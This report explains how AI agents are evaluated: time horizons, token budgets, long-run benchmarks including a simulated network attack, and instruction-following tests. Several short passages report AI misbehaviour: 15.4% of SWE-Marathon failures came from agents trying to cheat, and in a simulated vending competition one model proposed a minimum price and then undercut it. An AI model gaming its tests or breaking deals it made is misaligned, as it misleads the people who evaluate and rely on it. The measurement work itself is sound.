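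METR says it has limited capacity and gives priority to tests that inform assessments of risk from autonomous AI. Open-weight models also take extra preparation, because METR has to find a provider that runs the model correctly and will not keep copies of METR's private tasks. It could keep the tasks private by hosting the weights itself, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but the largest models need a lot of hardware.

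### How precise the estimates are

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To locate the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those.

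Time-horizon estimates became imprecise well before they reached 16 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks and on how the curve is fitted. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its use of regularisation, which limits how extreme a fitted curve can be, and this lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

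Estimates of how long tasks take people are another source of error. METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But some failures are evidence that a task takes longer than the person spent on it. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, models' horizons rose by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the rate of growth.

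Small differences in time horizon between models mean little, especially between open-weight and closed ones. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models' horizons rose from one to four hours during 2025, a range in which METR's original suite had only 14 tasks. A developer that trained a model heavily on similar work could raise its measured horizon a lot if the model succeeded on just a few more of those tasks.

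METR's later work, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), includes tasks that take humans far longer than those in the original suite. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent closed models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR also added tasks that require more judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

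Most of METR's earlier tasks are self-contained and have a clear test of success, and the people it times usually know as little about the project as the model does. Work inside a company is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80% horizons that METR's trend would predict with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. The predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. They are extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but a gap this large is hard to explain by noise alone. METR also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks.

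### How small errors add up

A simple model shows why long tasks are so demanding. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the whole task. The agent then succeeds with probability p × p × … × p, or pⁿ. To find the number of steps at which half of all runs have failed, set pⁿ = 0.5 and take logarithms:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

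If p is 99%, this gives 0.693 / 0.01005, or about 69 steps. If p is 99.9%, it gives about 693. Improving from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the longest feasible task ten times longer, though a short test might barely register the change. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model can manage.

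Under the simple model, 80% of runs still succeed after ln 0.8 / ln p steps, and 50% after ln 0.5 / ln p steps. The ratio of the second number to the first is ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1, whatever the value of p. If the number of steps grows in proportion to human time, every language model's 50% horizon should therefore be 3.1 times its 80% horizon. In METR's 2025 data, the ratio is about 4.5 for o3 and 8.3 for DeepSeek-R1-0528, so success falls more gradually with task length than it would with a constant error rate. A likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, so a language model fails some short tasks and solves some long ones.

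Agents can also repair their mistakes, for example by running their code, seeing an error message and correcting the fault. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of those mistakes in time. Only 0.1% of steps then cause a lasting failure, and half of the runs survive to about step 693 instead of step 69. Two models with the same accuracy per step can thus have very different endurance. Mistakes are easier to repair in software, because tests and error messages reveal many of them soon after the agent makes them.

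### Why repeated attempts may not help

Independence is equally doubtful when an agent attempts the same task several times. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds half the time would then have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts.

*Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article* used this formula to argue that cheap Chinese models could mostly match the best American ones by trying twice. A commenter objected that attempts at the same task are unlikely to be independent, so the author checked METR's results task by task. Kimi K2 Thinking almost always failed tasks beyond a certain length, including some that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes solved. The author conceded that the method was flawed and that extra attempts would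 not help much on those tasks.

An average success rate doesn't show whether a model fails on the same tasks every time. A model that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half scores 50%, and so does a model that has a 50% chance of solving each task. With a second attempt, the first model still scores 50%, while the second reaches 75%. A buyer needs the success rate on each task to predict how much retries will help.

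### Separating execution from planning

When an agent fails a long task, it may have chosen a bad plan, lacked some knowledge, or made a slip while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate the ability to carry out a plan, which they call execution.

Each model was given a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It needed no facts beyond those in the dictionary, and it didn't have to plan because the words determined each step. A turn counted as correct if the model changed the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong. An early mistake therefore didn't automatically spoil the score for later turns.

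The larger models made almost no errors on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning, even the best of them in the main test, the open-weight Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A model with a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would complete 15 turns without a mistake in half of its runs, so Qwen3-32B's accuracy must have fallen after its nearly perfect start.

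There were two plausible explanations: the growing conversation might have made the lookup harder, or the model might have been influenced by its own mistakes. The researchers separated the two by editing the conversation history. When every earlier answer was correct, very large open-weight models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the lower accuracy at turn 100 fell. They call this effect self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue text in a plausible way, so a model is more likely to produce a wrong sum when the conversation is already full of them.

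Errors in a long run can cause more errors. The formula pⁿ does not capture this, because it assumes the same chance of success, p, at each of n steps. Larger models handled long conversations better, but their earlier mistakes still led to new ones. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. A separate test measured how many numbers a model could add in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six, while DeepSeek-R1 could add over 100. GPT-5 added the most, at 2,176, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet at 432.

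These models are all from 2025, and the task is much simpler than real work. It has one correct path and gives no credit for repairing a mistake. Sinha and colleagues regard success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. However, they also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including GAIA, whose questions require web searches and other tools.

One remedy for models that do not reason is to remove old turns from the conversation, which reduced self-conditioning in the experiment. This works for a running total because the model needs only the latest number, but in practical work the history also holds decisions and discoveries that the agent will need again. Dropping earlier reasoning hurt MiniMax-M2 but mostly helped Qwen3.8-Flash. It is probably best to keep the useful facts and remove the failed attempts, although a scaffold can't always distinguish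 them.

### The effect of the token budget

An agent that runs out of tokens fails the task, even if it would have finished with a few more. A model's measured time horizon therefore depends on its token budget.

The AI safety firm Lyptus Research applied METR's method to 291 hacking tasks with the help of ten professional security experts. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

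The larger budget may not account for all of the improvement. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. If the model started those tasks afresh, it also got a second attempt at them. If it solves a task half the time with either budget, rerunning only the failures would raise its expected success rate on that task to 75% without any benefit from the extra tokens. Lyptus could measure this effect by rerunning the same failures with two million tokens.

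UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows the effect of a token budget more directly. It describes six hacking tasks that take experts eight hours or more. With 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

AISI keeps the token limit even though it knows the limit understates what models can do. A fixed limit makes results comparable over time, and without one the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. AISI states the limit with each result. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes. A government worried about a well-funded attacker would learn more from a test with a much higher limit.

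AISI finds that recent models benefit the most from high token limits. Of the six open-weight models in its 2025 tests, METR expected only Qwen2.5-72B to gain substantially from a larger budget. A low limit can therefore understate a strong model's lead over a weak one, because it stops the strong model while it is still making progress.

Evaluators can avoid depending on one token limit by plotting success against tokens used. METR did this for the DeepSeek and Qwen models by counting a run as a failure at every budget smaller than the number of tokens it needed to finish. This gives results for many budgets from a single set of runs, but the results for smaller budgets could be too low if an agent that knew it had fewer tokens would have used them more sparingly.

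### How to count tokens

An agent rereads its context at each step, so the total number of tokens it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. CAISI weights output tokens at 100%, unique input tokens at 23% and total input tokens at 2%, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

Suppose an agent writes 300 tokens at each step and its tools return 700. The scaffold sends back the whole history every time, and only the tools' replies count as unique input. Leaving out the initial instructions, the run uses up its budget like this:

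| Steps | Output | Unique input | Total input | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 | 69,300 | 4.95 million | 145,000 |
| 200 | 60,000 | 139,300 | 19.9 million | 490,000 |
| 294 | 88,200 | 205,100 | 43.1 million | 997,000 |

At 200 steps, for example, the weighted total is 60,000 + 0.23 × 139,300 + 0.02 × 19,900,000 ≈ 490,000. Rereading makes up about four-fifths of this, even though its weight is only 0.02.

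CAISI's budget of 500,000 weighted tokens for SWE-bench Verified would stop this agent after 202 steps, and its budget of one million for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond would stop it after 294. Doubling the budget allows only 46% more steps, and the agent could gain more by keeping tool outputs short. A scaffold that replaced old messages with a summary would also allow more steps, but it might lose important information.

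For ExploitBench, CAISI instead limited the model to 300 messages per task. This favours models that do a lot in each message, while a token limit favours models that read and write little.

Even a precise token budget is ambiguous without a rule for counting tokens. A limit of 2.5 million unweighted tokens would end the run in the table after 70 steps if reread tokens counted in full, but after 2,500 steps if they did not count.

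## Endurance: what long runs have shown

Evaluators have tested the endurance of open-weight models mainly with a simulated network attack, a simulated business and large programming projects. Many of these runs use tens of millions of tokens, far more than any model can read at once, so the agent has to keep track of what it has done.

### A network attack in 32 steps

UK AISI's "The Last Ones" is a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines on four subnets. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete the 32 steps of an attack in order, which would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI gives each model 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens. The main score is the average number of steps completed, so a run that stops halfway gets partial credit.

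GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps. NIST reports that in the joint test by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its 10 runs, while the best closed models did so in six and seven. With so few runs, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

The closed models also got further when they failed. If a complete run counts as 32 steps, Kimi K3's nine incomplete runs averaged about 15 steps. A closed model with six complete runs and an overall average of 28.5 steps would have averaged about 23 in its four incomplete runs.

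GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model but stalled at step 11. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI found broadly the same pattern on its other simulated networks.

The test is easier than an attack on a well-protected company. It has no defenders, its designers built in a route to the end, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. An agent can therefore try the same step hundreds of times, using up only tokens, so persistence helps more than it would on a real network.

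### A year of running vending machines

In Vending-Bench 2, by Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. Epoch AI explains that the score is the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

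A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million output tokens, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. The agent can see only about 69,000 tokens at a time because the scaffold trims the conversation, so it has to rely on notes and reminders that it writes for itself. These were the top five models in spring 2026:

| Model | Type | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
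| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | $7,204 |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | $6,144 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | closed | $5,940 |
| GLM-5.1 | open-weight | $5,634 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | $5,478 |

GLM-5.1 finished with 78% as much money as the leader and slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro. All five finished with far less than the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could reach.

The final balance measures more than endurance. The top models used their tools as consistently late in the year as early on, so the differences between them may come mostly from the prices they negotiated. The agent also pays $100 for every million tokens it writes. Over a year this costs between $6,000 and $10,000, so a model that writes less can finish thousands of dollars ahead without being better at business.

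Backlund and Petersson's paper on the original Vending-Bench gives the clearest account of how runs fail. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders they had placed, or went off on long tangents from which they rarely recovered. These failures did not cluster around the time the context filled up, so lack of memory was probably not the main cause. The models in that paper are much older than the ones in the table.

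In a more recent version, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran competing vending machines on the same simulated street. Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That figure is not comparable with the solo results because each model's income depended on what its rivals did. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it.

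### Programming projects that take people weeks

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 projects that the researchers estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. One is to write a C compiler in the programming language Rust, and another is to build a working copy of the messaging program Slack. An agent gets two to ten hours, depending on the project, and is not told the limit.

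A submission usually has to satisfy every hidden test to pass, and there are about 900 for the C compiler. For projects such as the Slack copy, another agent also opens the finished program in a browser and tries to use it. One submission failed because users couldn't get past the registration window, although it had passed all the checks on its server.

The researchers tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold, with five attempts at each project. The open-weight models were Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. No combination passed more than 30% of its runs, and in a talk about the benchmark, Desai gave the best rate as 26%. The average run used 27.2 million tokens and the longest used 877 million. The models wrote only about 0.5% of all the tokens. Most of the rest came from rereading the instructions and the growing history.

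The scaffold greatly affected how long a model worked. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run in Terminus 2, an open-source scaffold, and 4.8 million in OpenAI's Codex. A model that seems to lack endurance in one scaffold may therefore work much longer in another.

For newer open-weight models, the best-known scores come from their developers. Z.ai reported 13% for GLM-5.2 on SWE-Marathon, and LLM Stats' *SWE-Marathon* marks the figure as self-reported. This was half of Claude Opus 4.8's score, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*. GLM-5.2 compared better with its rivals in Z.ai's other long tests. On PostTrainBench, where an agent uses one graphics processor to improve small models, Z.ai put GLM-5.2 ahead of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and behind only Opus 4.8. On FrontierSWE, a set of open-ended engineering projects,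 it reported 74.4% for GLM-5.2, one point behind Opus 4.8 and slightly ahead of GPT-5.5.

Z.ai's FrontierSWE figure of 74.4% for GLM-5.2 appears to measure how the model did against the other models tested, not the share of tasks it completed. CodeSOTA's *FrontierSWE* labels this measure "dominance". CodeSOTA's list of public results gives Opus 4.8 83%, GPT-5.5 79%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 32% and Kimi K2.6 29%. Z.ai's figure for Opus 4.8 is about eight points lower than CodeSOTA's, so Z.ai probably used different runs or a different group of models, and its figure for GLM-5.2 can't be compared directly with CodeSOTA's results.

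FrontierSWE has since changed its scoring. Version 2, from September 2026, has 34 tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another language or training a weather-forecasting model, and allows up to 20 hours for each. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, a model now earns between 0 and 100% on each task, every model uses the same simple scaffold, and the headline score averages five runs per task.

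Moonshot's launch results for Kimi K3 also included SWE-Marathon. scaling01 considers it one of the more informative of Moonshot's eight coding benchmarks because of its scope and length, and concludes from the published scores that K3 is comparable to the leading American models at coding. However, none of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks tested hacking. A week later, the government institutes found K3 far behind on a long hacking task.

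On a 30-task coding test in Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, a Google site, Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the newest open-weight models, appears directly below GPT-6 Astra, which passed 28.0% of its runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 40.0%. The plausible range for Astra is 13.3% to 42.0%, so the test cannot reliably separate these models. On average, Astra's runs got 82.2% of the way to a complete solution, progress that pass-or-fail scoring hides.

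MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, uses even longer runs. An agent must recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. It can read the documentation, run the original program as often as it likes and check its work against some of the tests. Epoch AI withholds the remaining tests, about a third on average, and counts a task as solved only if the new program passes every test. The leaderboard has 30 tasks. Agents get three attempts at each, with up to ten billion tokens and seven days per attempt.

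The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led in June 2026 with 56%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 32%. All three are closed models. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes how Opus 4.7 recreated gotree, a 16,000-line biology program, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI guesses that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks.

Even that run failed under the strict rule, because the best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. The models have probably also seen the original programs' code in training. Epoch AI checked for signs of memorisation and found that agents recreated some programs without such signs and failed on others with them, so memorisation does not seem to explain most of the results.

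### Missing skills and lost threads

GLM-5.2 may have stalled in the network attack because it lacked the skill for step 12, or because it lost track of its plan or of something it had discovered earlier. AISI cannot tell which from its records. The steps come in a fixed order, so a model that can't do step 12 can't get past step 11, however well it sustains a long run.

Small differences in skill also add up over 32 steps. If a model has the same chance of getting past every step, it needs a 93.1% chance per step to complete the whole attack in 10% of runs, and a 98.7% chance to complete it in 65%. A gap of less than six percentage points per step could explain why Kimi K3 finished once in ten runs and the best closed models six or seven times, even if K3's endurance is just as good.

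If all ten runs end at the same step, the model probably lacks a skill that step requires. If they end at many different steps, chance errors or a gradual loss of control are more likely causes.

An evaluator could get better evidence by completing the first 11 steps themselves, then giving a new agent the resulting access and a short list of findings. If the agent gets past step 12, the long history had probably held the model back. The list needs care because picking the important facts out of a long record is part of endurance, and a summary does that work for the agent.

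The evaluator could also leave the stalled run as it is, supply only the result of step 12, such as a working password, and see whether the agent continues. The evaluator would learn most by running both tests.

| New agent starting at step 12 | Stalled run after help with step 12 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Continues | The model lacks a skill for step 12 |
| Succeeds | Stays stuck | The model lost track during the long run |
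| Succeeds | Continues | Bad luck or a confusion limited to that step |
| Fails | Stays stuck | Both problems, or later steps are also too hard |

AISI's published results for GLM-5.2 include neither test.

Another approach is to test each step as a separate short task. If a model passes each of the 32 steps 97% of the time, it should complete the whole chain in about 38% of runs. If it completes only 10%, the shortfall comes from doing the steps in one long run. AISI's 70 short hacking tasks are similar, but they test general skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering, not the particular steps of the network. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on these tasks at all four levels of difficulty. A broad lack of skill is therefore less likely to explain the stall, but GLM-5.2 could still lack one technique that the network requires.

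Evaluators can also vary the size of a task while keeping its type the same, as MirrorCode does. Its programs range from small utilities to ones with around 100,000 lines of code. If a model can recreate only the small ones, poor endurance may be the reason, although large programs also tend to have harder parts.

Tom Adamczewski, who designed MirrorCode, said on Epoch AI's podcast that agents can keep working on its tasks for many times the length of their context. He thinks this is because the tasks are specified precisely enough for agents to measure their progress. A network attack has no such specification, so a model might do well on MirrorCode and still lose track of its progress when attacking a network.

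Sinha and colleagues' experiment with running totals isolated a loss of endurance, because the models clearly had the skill the task required. But keeping a running total is much simpler than programming.

For real projects, researchers have mostly had to study records of failed runs. Desai and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to classify 746 failures from half of the SWE-Marathon projects. They set aside 141 in which the software crashed before the agent started and 79 that were unclear. The main causes of the other 526 were:

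| Main cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent submitted code that did not work | 41.6% |
| Time ran out | 31.4% |
| The agent tried to cheat | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped too early | 7.6% |
| The agent checked its work poorly | 4.0% |

In all but two of the 526 runs, better testing by the agent could plausibly have exposed the fault before it submitted its work. Inadequate testing is a weakness in long projects generally. However, the categories mostly describe how a run ended, which can leave the cause unclear. A run can time out because the problem was too hard or because the agent kept repeating steps without making progress.

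Some agents repeated themselves, and one made the same tool call 877 times in a row. In Kimi's own scaffold, the pass rate fell from 10.3% among runs with the least repetition to zero among those with the most. In Claude Code, it fell from 41.9% to 3.2%. But an agent that lacks a skill may also repeat itself because it has nothing better to try, so repetition can be a symptom of either poor endurance or missing skill.

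The evidence on memory has the same problem. When a conversation outgrows a model's context, the scaffold replaces older messages with a summary. None of the 71 Terminus 2 runs in which this happened passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. If summaries made no difference, the chance of all 71 failing would be about 0.1%. Summaries may lose information the agent needs, but they also occur mostly in long runs, and hard projects lead to long runs.

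Comparing runs within each project removes most of the effect of difficulty. The fifth of runs with the fewest tokens passed modestly more often than the fifth with the most, 11.3% of the time versus 8.3%. But the comparison combines strong and weak models, so it could hide a larger effect on some of them.

Context length could still have put some open-weight models at a disadvantage. Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax M2.7 had context windows of between 197,000 and 262,000 tokens, so they would have needed summaries much sooner than the closed models in Terminus 2, which had windows of a million. DeepSeek V4 Pro already had a million-token window, and Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 one of the same size.

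### Do open-weight models trail by more on long tasks?

AISI's results are the most direct evidence that open-weight models lag further behind closed models on long tasks than on short ones. GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind on the long attack but only about four months behind on short hacking tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was also further behind on the attack. The larger token budget for the long attack is unlikely to explain the difference, because when AISI repeated its short tests with 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

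Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* calls GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model that feels right as a general agent in coding scaffolds. It associates that threshold with Claude Opus 4.5, which was released 204 days earlier. The lag is the same as in AISI's long test, but it is based on one user's impression.

GLM-5.2's longer lag depends on a single step between two closed models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which came out only 73 days apart. Hosting could also account for part of the gap, since AISI used outside hosts for the open-weight models and SWE-Marathon accessed its own through OpenRouter. If a provider garbles one reply in a thousand, a run of 20 replies has a 2% chance of being affected, while a run of 3,000 has a 95% chance. A good agent can recover from most such faults, but they are more likely to spoil long runs than short ones.

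DeepSeek V4 Pro also did poorly on long programming projects. It matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in DeepSeek's own tests, but in CodeSOTA's list of FrontierSWE results its dominance score is 32%, against 61% and 59% for those two models. If dominance measures how models fare against each other, it could turn a small but consistent disadvantage into a large gap, but a model that was level with the other two would not be so far behind.

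The programming results for GLM-5.2 are less clear. It scored half as much as Opus 4.8 on SWE-Marathon and trailed it by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of much smaller jobs. The odds of success give a fairer comparison of these gaps than percentages, which make the SWE-Marathon gap sound much worse.

| Benchmark | Tester | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8's odds relative to GLM-5.2's |
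|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | CAISI | 75.3% | 87.1% | 2.2 times |
| PortBench | CAISI | 41.7% | 60.7% | 2.2 times |
| SWE-Marathon | Z.ai | 13% | about 26% | 2.4 times |

By this measure, Opus 4.8's lead is about the same on all three. The calculation is rough because it assumes all tasks in a benchmark are equally hard, and SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks. But it doesn't show GLM-5.2 falling further behind as programming jobs get longer.

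AISI's newest result also suggests that the gap does not grow with task length, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of four to five months on simulated networks is close to GLM-5.2's lag on short tasks. The evidence for a longer lag on long tasks is therefore fairly good for DeepSeek V4 Pro, weaker for GLM-5.2, and doubtful for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Running open-weight and closed models on MirrorCode's small, medium and large programs would be a better test, because the type of work would stay the same while its length changed.

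## Instruction following: doing exactly what was asked

If a user asks for the capital of Australia in one word, the reply "The capital is Canberra" shows capability but breaks the instruction. A rigid grader can mistake this kind of format error for missing knowledge. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), two open-weight models, Code World Model and Llama 4 Maverick, occasionally gave badly formatted answers to multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. Meta used a language model to extract the intended answers, which makes sense in a test of knowledge, but a test of instruction following should count the same replies as failures. Refusals are also easy to mistake for failures to follow instructions. In Meta's hacking exercises, gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice without attempting the task, and Meta thinks these replies might be "soft refusals".

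### Constraints that a program can check

The simplest tests use constraints that a short program can check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a ban on commas. The program applies a strict check and a loose one. The loose check also tests versions of the reply without its first line, its last line or its bold and italic markers, and passes the reply if any version meets the constraint. It therefore accepts an email that ends with the right phrase in bold, but it can also pass a reply that was too long until the program removed a line.

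IFEval soon became too easy. By 2025, some models with only two billion parameters scored over 80%. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik et al., 2025) showed that models had largely learned IFEval's 25 types of constraint instead of a general skill at following instructions. The paper introduced IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, such as writing two statements for every question. Claude 4 Sonnet and the open-weight Qwen3-32B both scored below 50%. Training a small open-weight model, Tülu 3 8B, on IFEval's constraints and 29 others raised its IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2%, but its IFBench score only from 25.5% to 44.6%.

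Scores on IFBench have since risen a lot. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* puts xAI's Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, with the open-weight MiniMax-M3 close behind at 82.9%. On the general index, however, MiniMax-M3 scored 44 in June, seven points below GLM-5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). Ai2 (2026), the research institute behind IFBench, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of the general index in May but scored below 59% on IFBench. A high IFBench score could partly reflect training on similar constraints, since Pyatkin and colleagues published their 29 types of training constraint along with the programs that check them.

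### Scoring each constraint or the whole prompt

Evaluators can report the share of individual constraints that a model meets, or the share of prompts for which it meets all of them. In 2023, GPT-4 met 83.6% of IFEval's constraints but met all the constraints in only 76.9% of its prompts. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) uses the names "soft satisfaction rate" for the average share of constraints met and "hard satisfaction rate" for the share of replies that meet them all.

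The gap grows with the number of constraints. If a model meets each of three constraints 90% of the time, and the constraints are independent, it satisfies the whole prompt

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%

of the time. Without independence, the figure can be anywhere from 70%, if the model never breaks two constraints in the same reply, to 90%, if it always breaks all three together. With 12 independent constraints it would be 28%. Real instructions for agents can be that demanding. *SEIF* (2026) describes AgentIF, a benchmark taken from 50 practical applications, whose instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. IFBench reveals little about this problem because 256 of its prompts have one constraint and the other 44 have two, according to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026).

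*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines up to three of IFBench's constraints in conversations of four to ten user turns. It scores only the last reply, which must meet every constraint from the whole conversation. A second set of tasks has requirements, such as tone, that mostly need a language model to grade them. The table shows how often six of the 14 models tested met every requirement of a task.

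| Model | Type | One constraint | Three constraints | All format tasks | Model-graded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 59.3% | 31.6% | 48.4% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 40.7% | 15.3% | 31.5% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | open-weight | 38.6% | 13.5% | 28.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | open-weight | 38.6% | 12.1% | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | open-weight | 25.5% | 7.0% | 18.2% | 60.1% |
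| Qwen3 32B | open-weight | 16.4% | 4.2% | 11.9% | 55.4% |

Extra constraints gave the model more chances to miss one, but did not make each one harder to meet. The failures tended to occur together. Qwen3.6 27B met 41.4% of the individual constraints in the three-constraint tasks, so it would have passed about 7% of those tasks if failures were independent, but it passed 13.5%. Every model had a higher pass rate than independence would predict. Xu and colleagues explain that in some tasks all the constraints are hard to meet, so failures cluster in those tasks.

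The table exaggerates the gap between open-weight and closed models. The closed models reasoned before answering, while all the open-weight models except gpt-oss-120b had reasoning switched off. Qwen3.5 27B, which isn't in the table, improved from 22.3% to 37.6% on the format tasks with reasoning on, which would put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. The sampling settings also mattered. With reasoning on, the smaller Qwen3.5 9B got stuck in loops and used up its token budget on 73% of tasks at a temperature of zero, compared with 2% at the developer's recommended settings.

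Some constraints also require a lot of skill, so a low score on them doesn't show that a model ignores its instructions. One such constraint is to write a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the 14 models failed it on every attempt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in four of 31 attempts.

### When the grader is a model

No simple program can check whether a reply is playful or suits a young audience, so evaluators use a language model as the grader. Xu and colleagues gave the same replies to three graders. On average, models passed 68.1% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 as grader, 64.3% with gpt-oss-120b and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. The graders ranked the models almost identically, so the choice of grader affects absolute scores more than rankings.

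The choice of grader can affect close comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6.0 points when Opus 4.6 graded the replies, but by only 1.6 points when GPT-5.5 graded them. Opus 4.6 had another advantage, because it also wrote the tasks and the researchers kept only those it could solve within eight attempts.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) measured graders' errors more directly. The researchers asked two closed models to write replies that met a constraint and replies that broke it, then had four open-weight models grade them. gpt-oss-120b wrongly rejected 11.5% of the compliant replies and wrongly accepted 0.7% of the noncompliant ones. A model that never broke a constraint would therefore score about 88% with this grader, or about 69% if it had to meet three constraints at once and the grader's errors were independent. The true rate of wrong rejections may be somewhat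 lower, because the researchers checked only some of the replies by hand and a few "compliant" ones may have broken their constraint.

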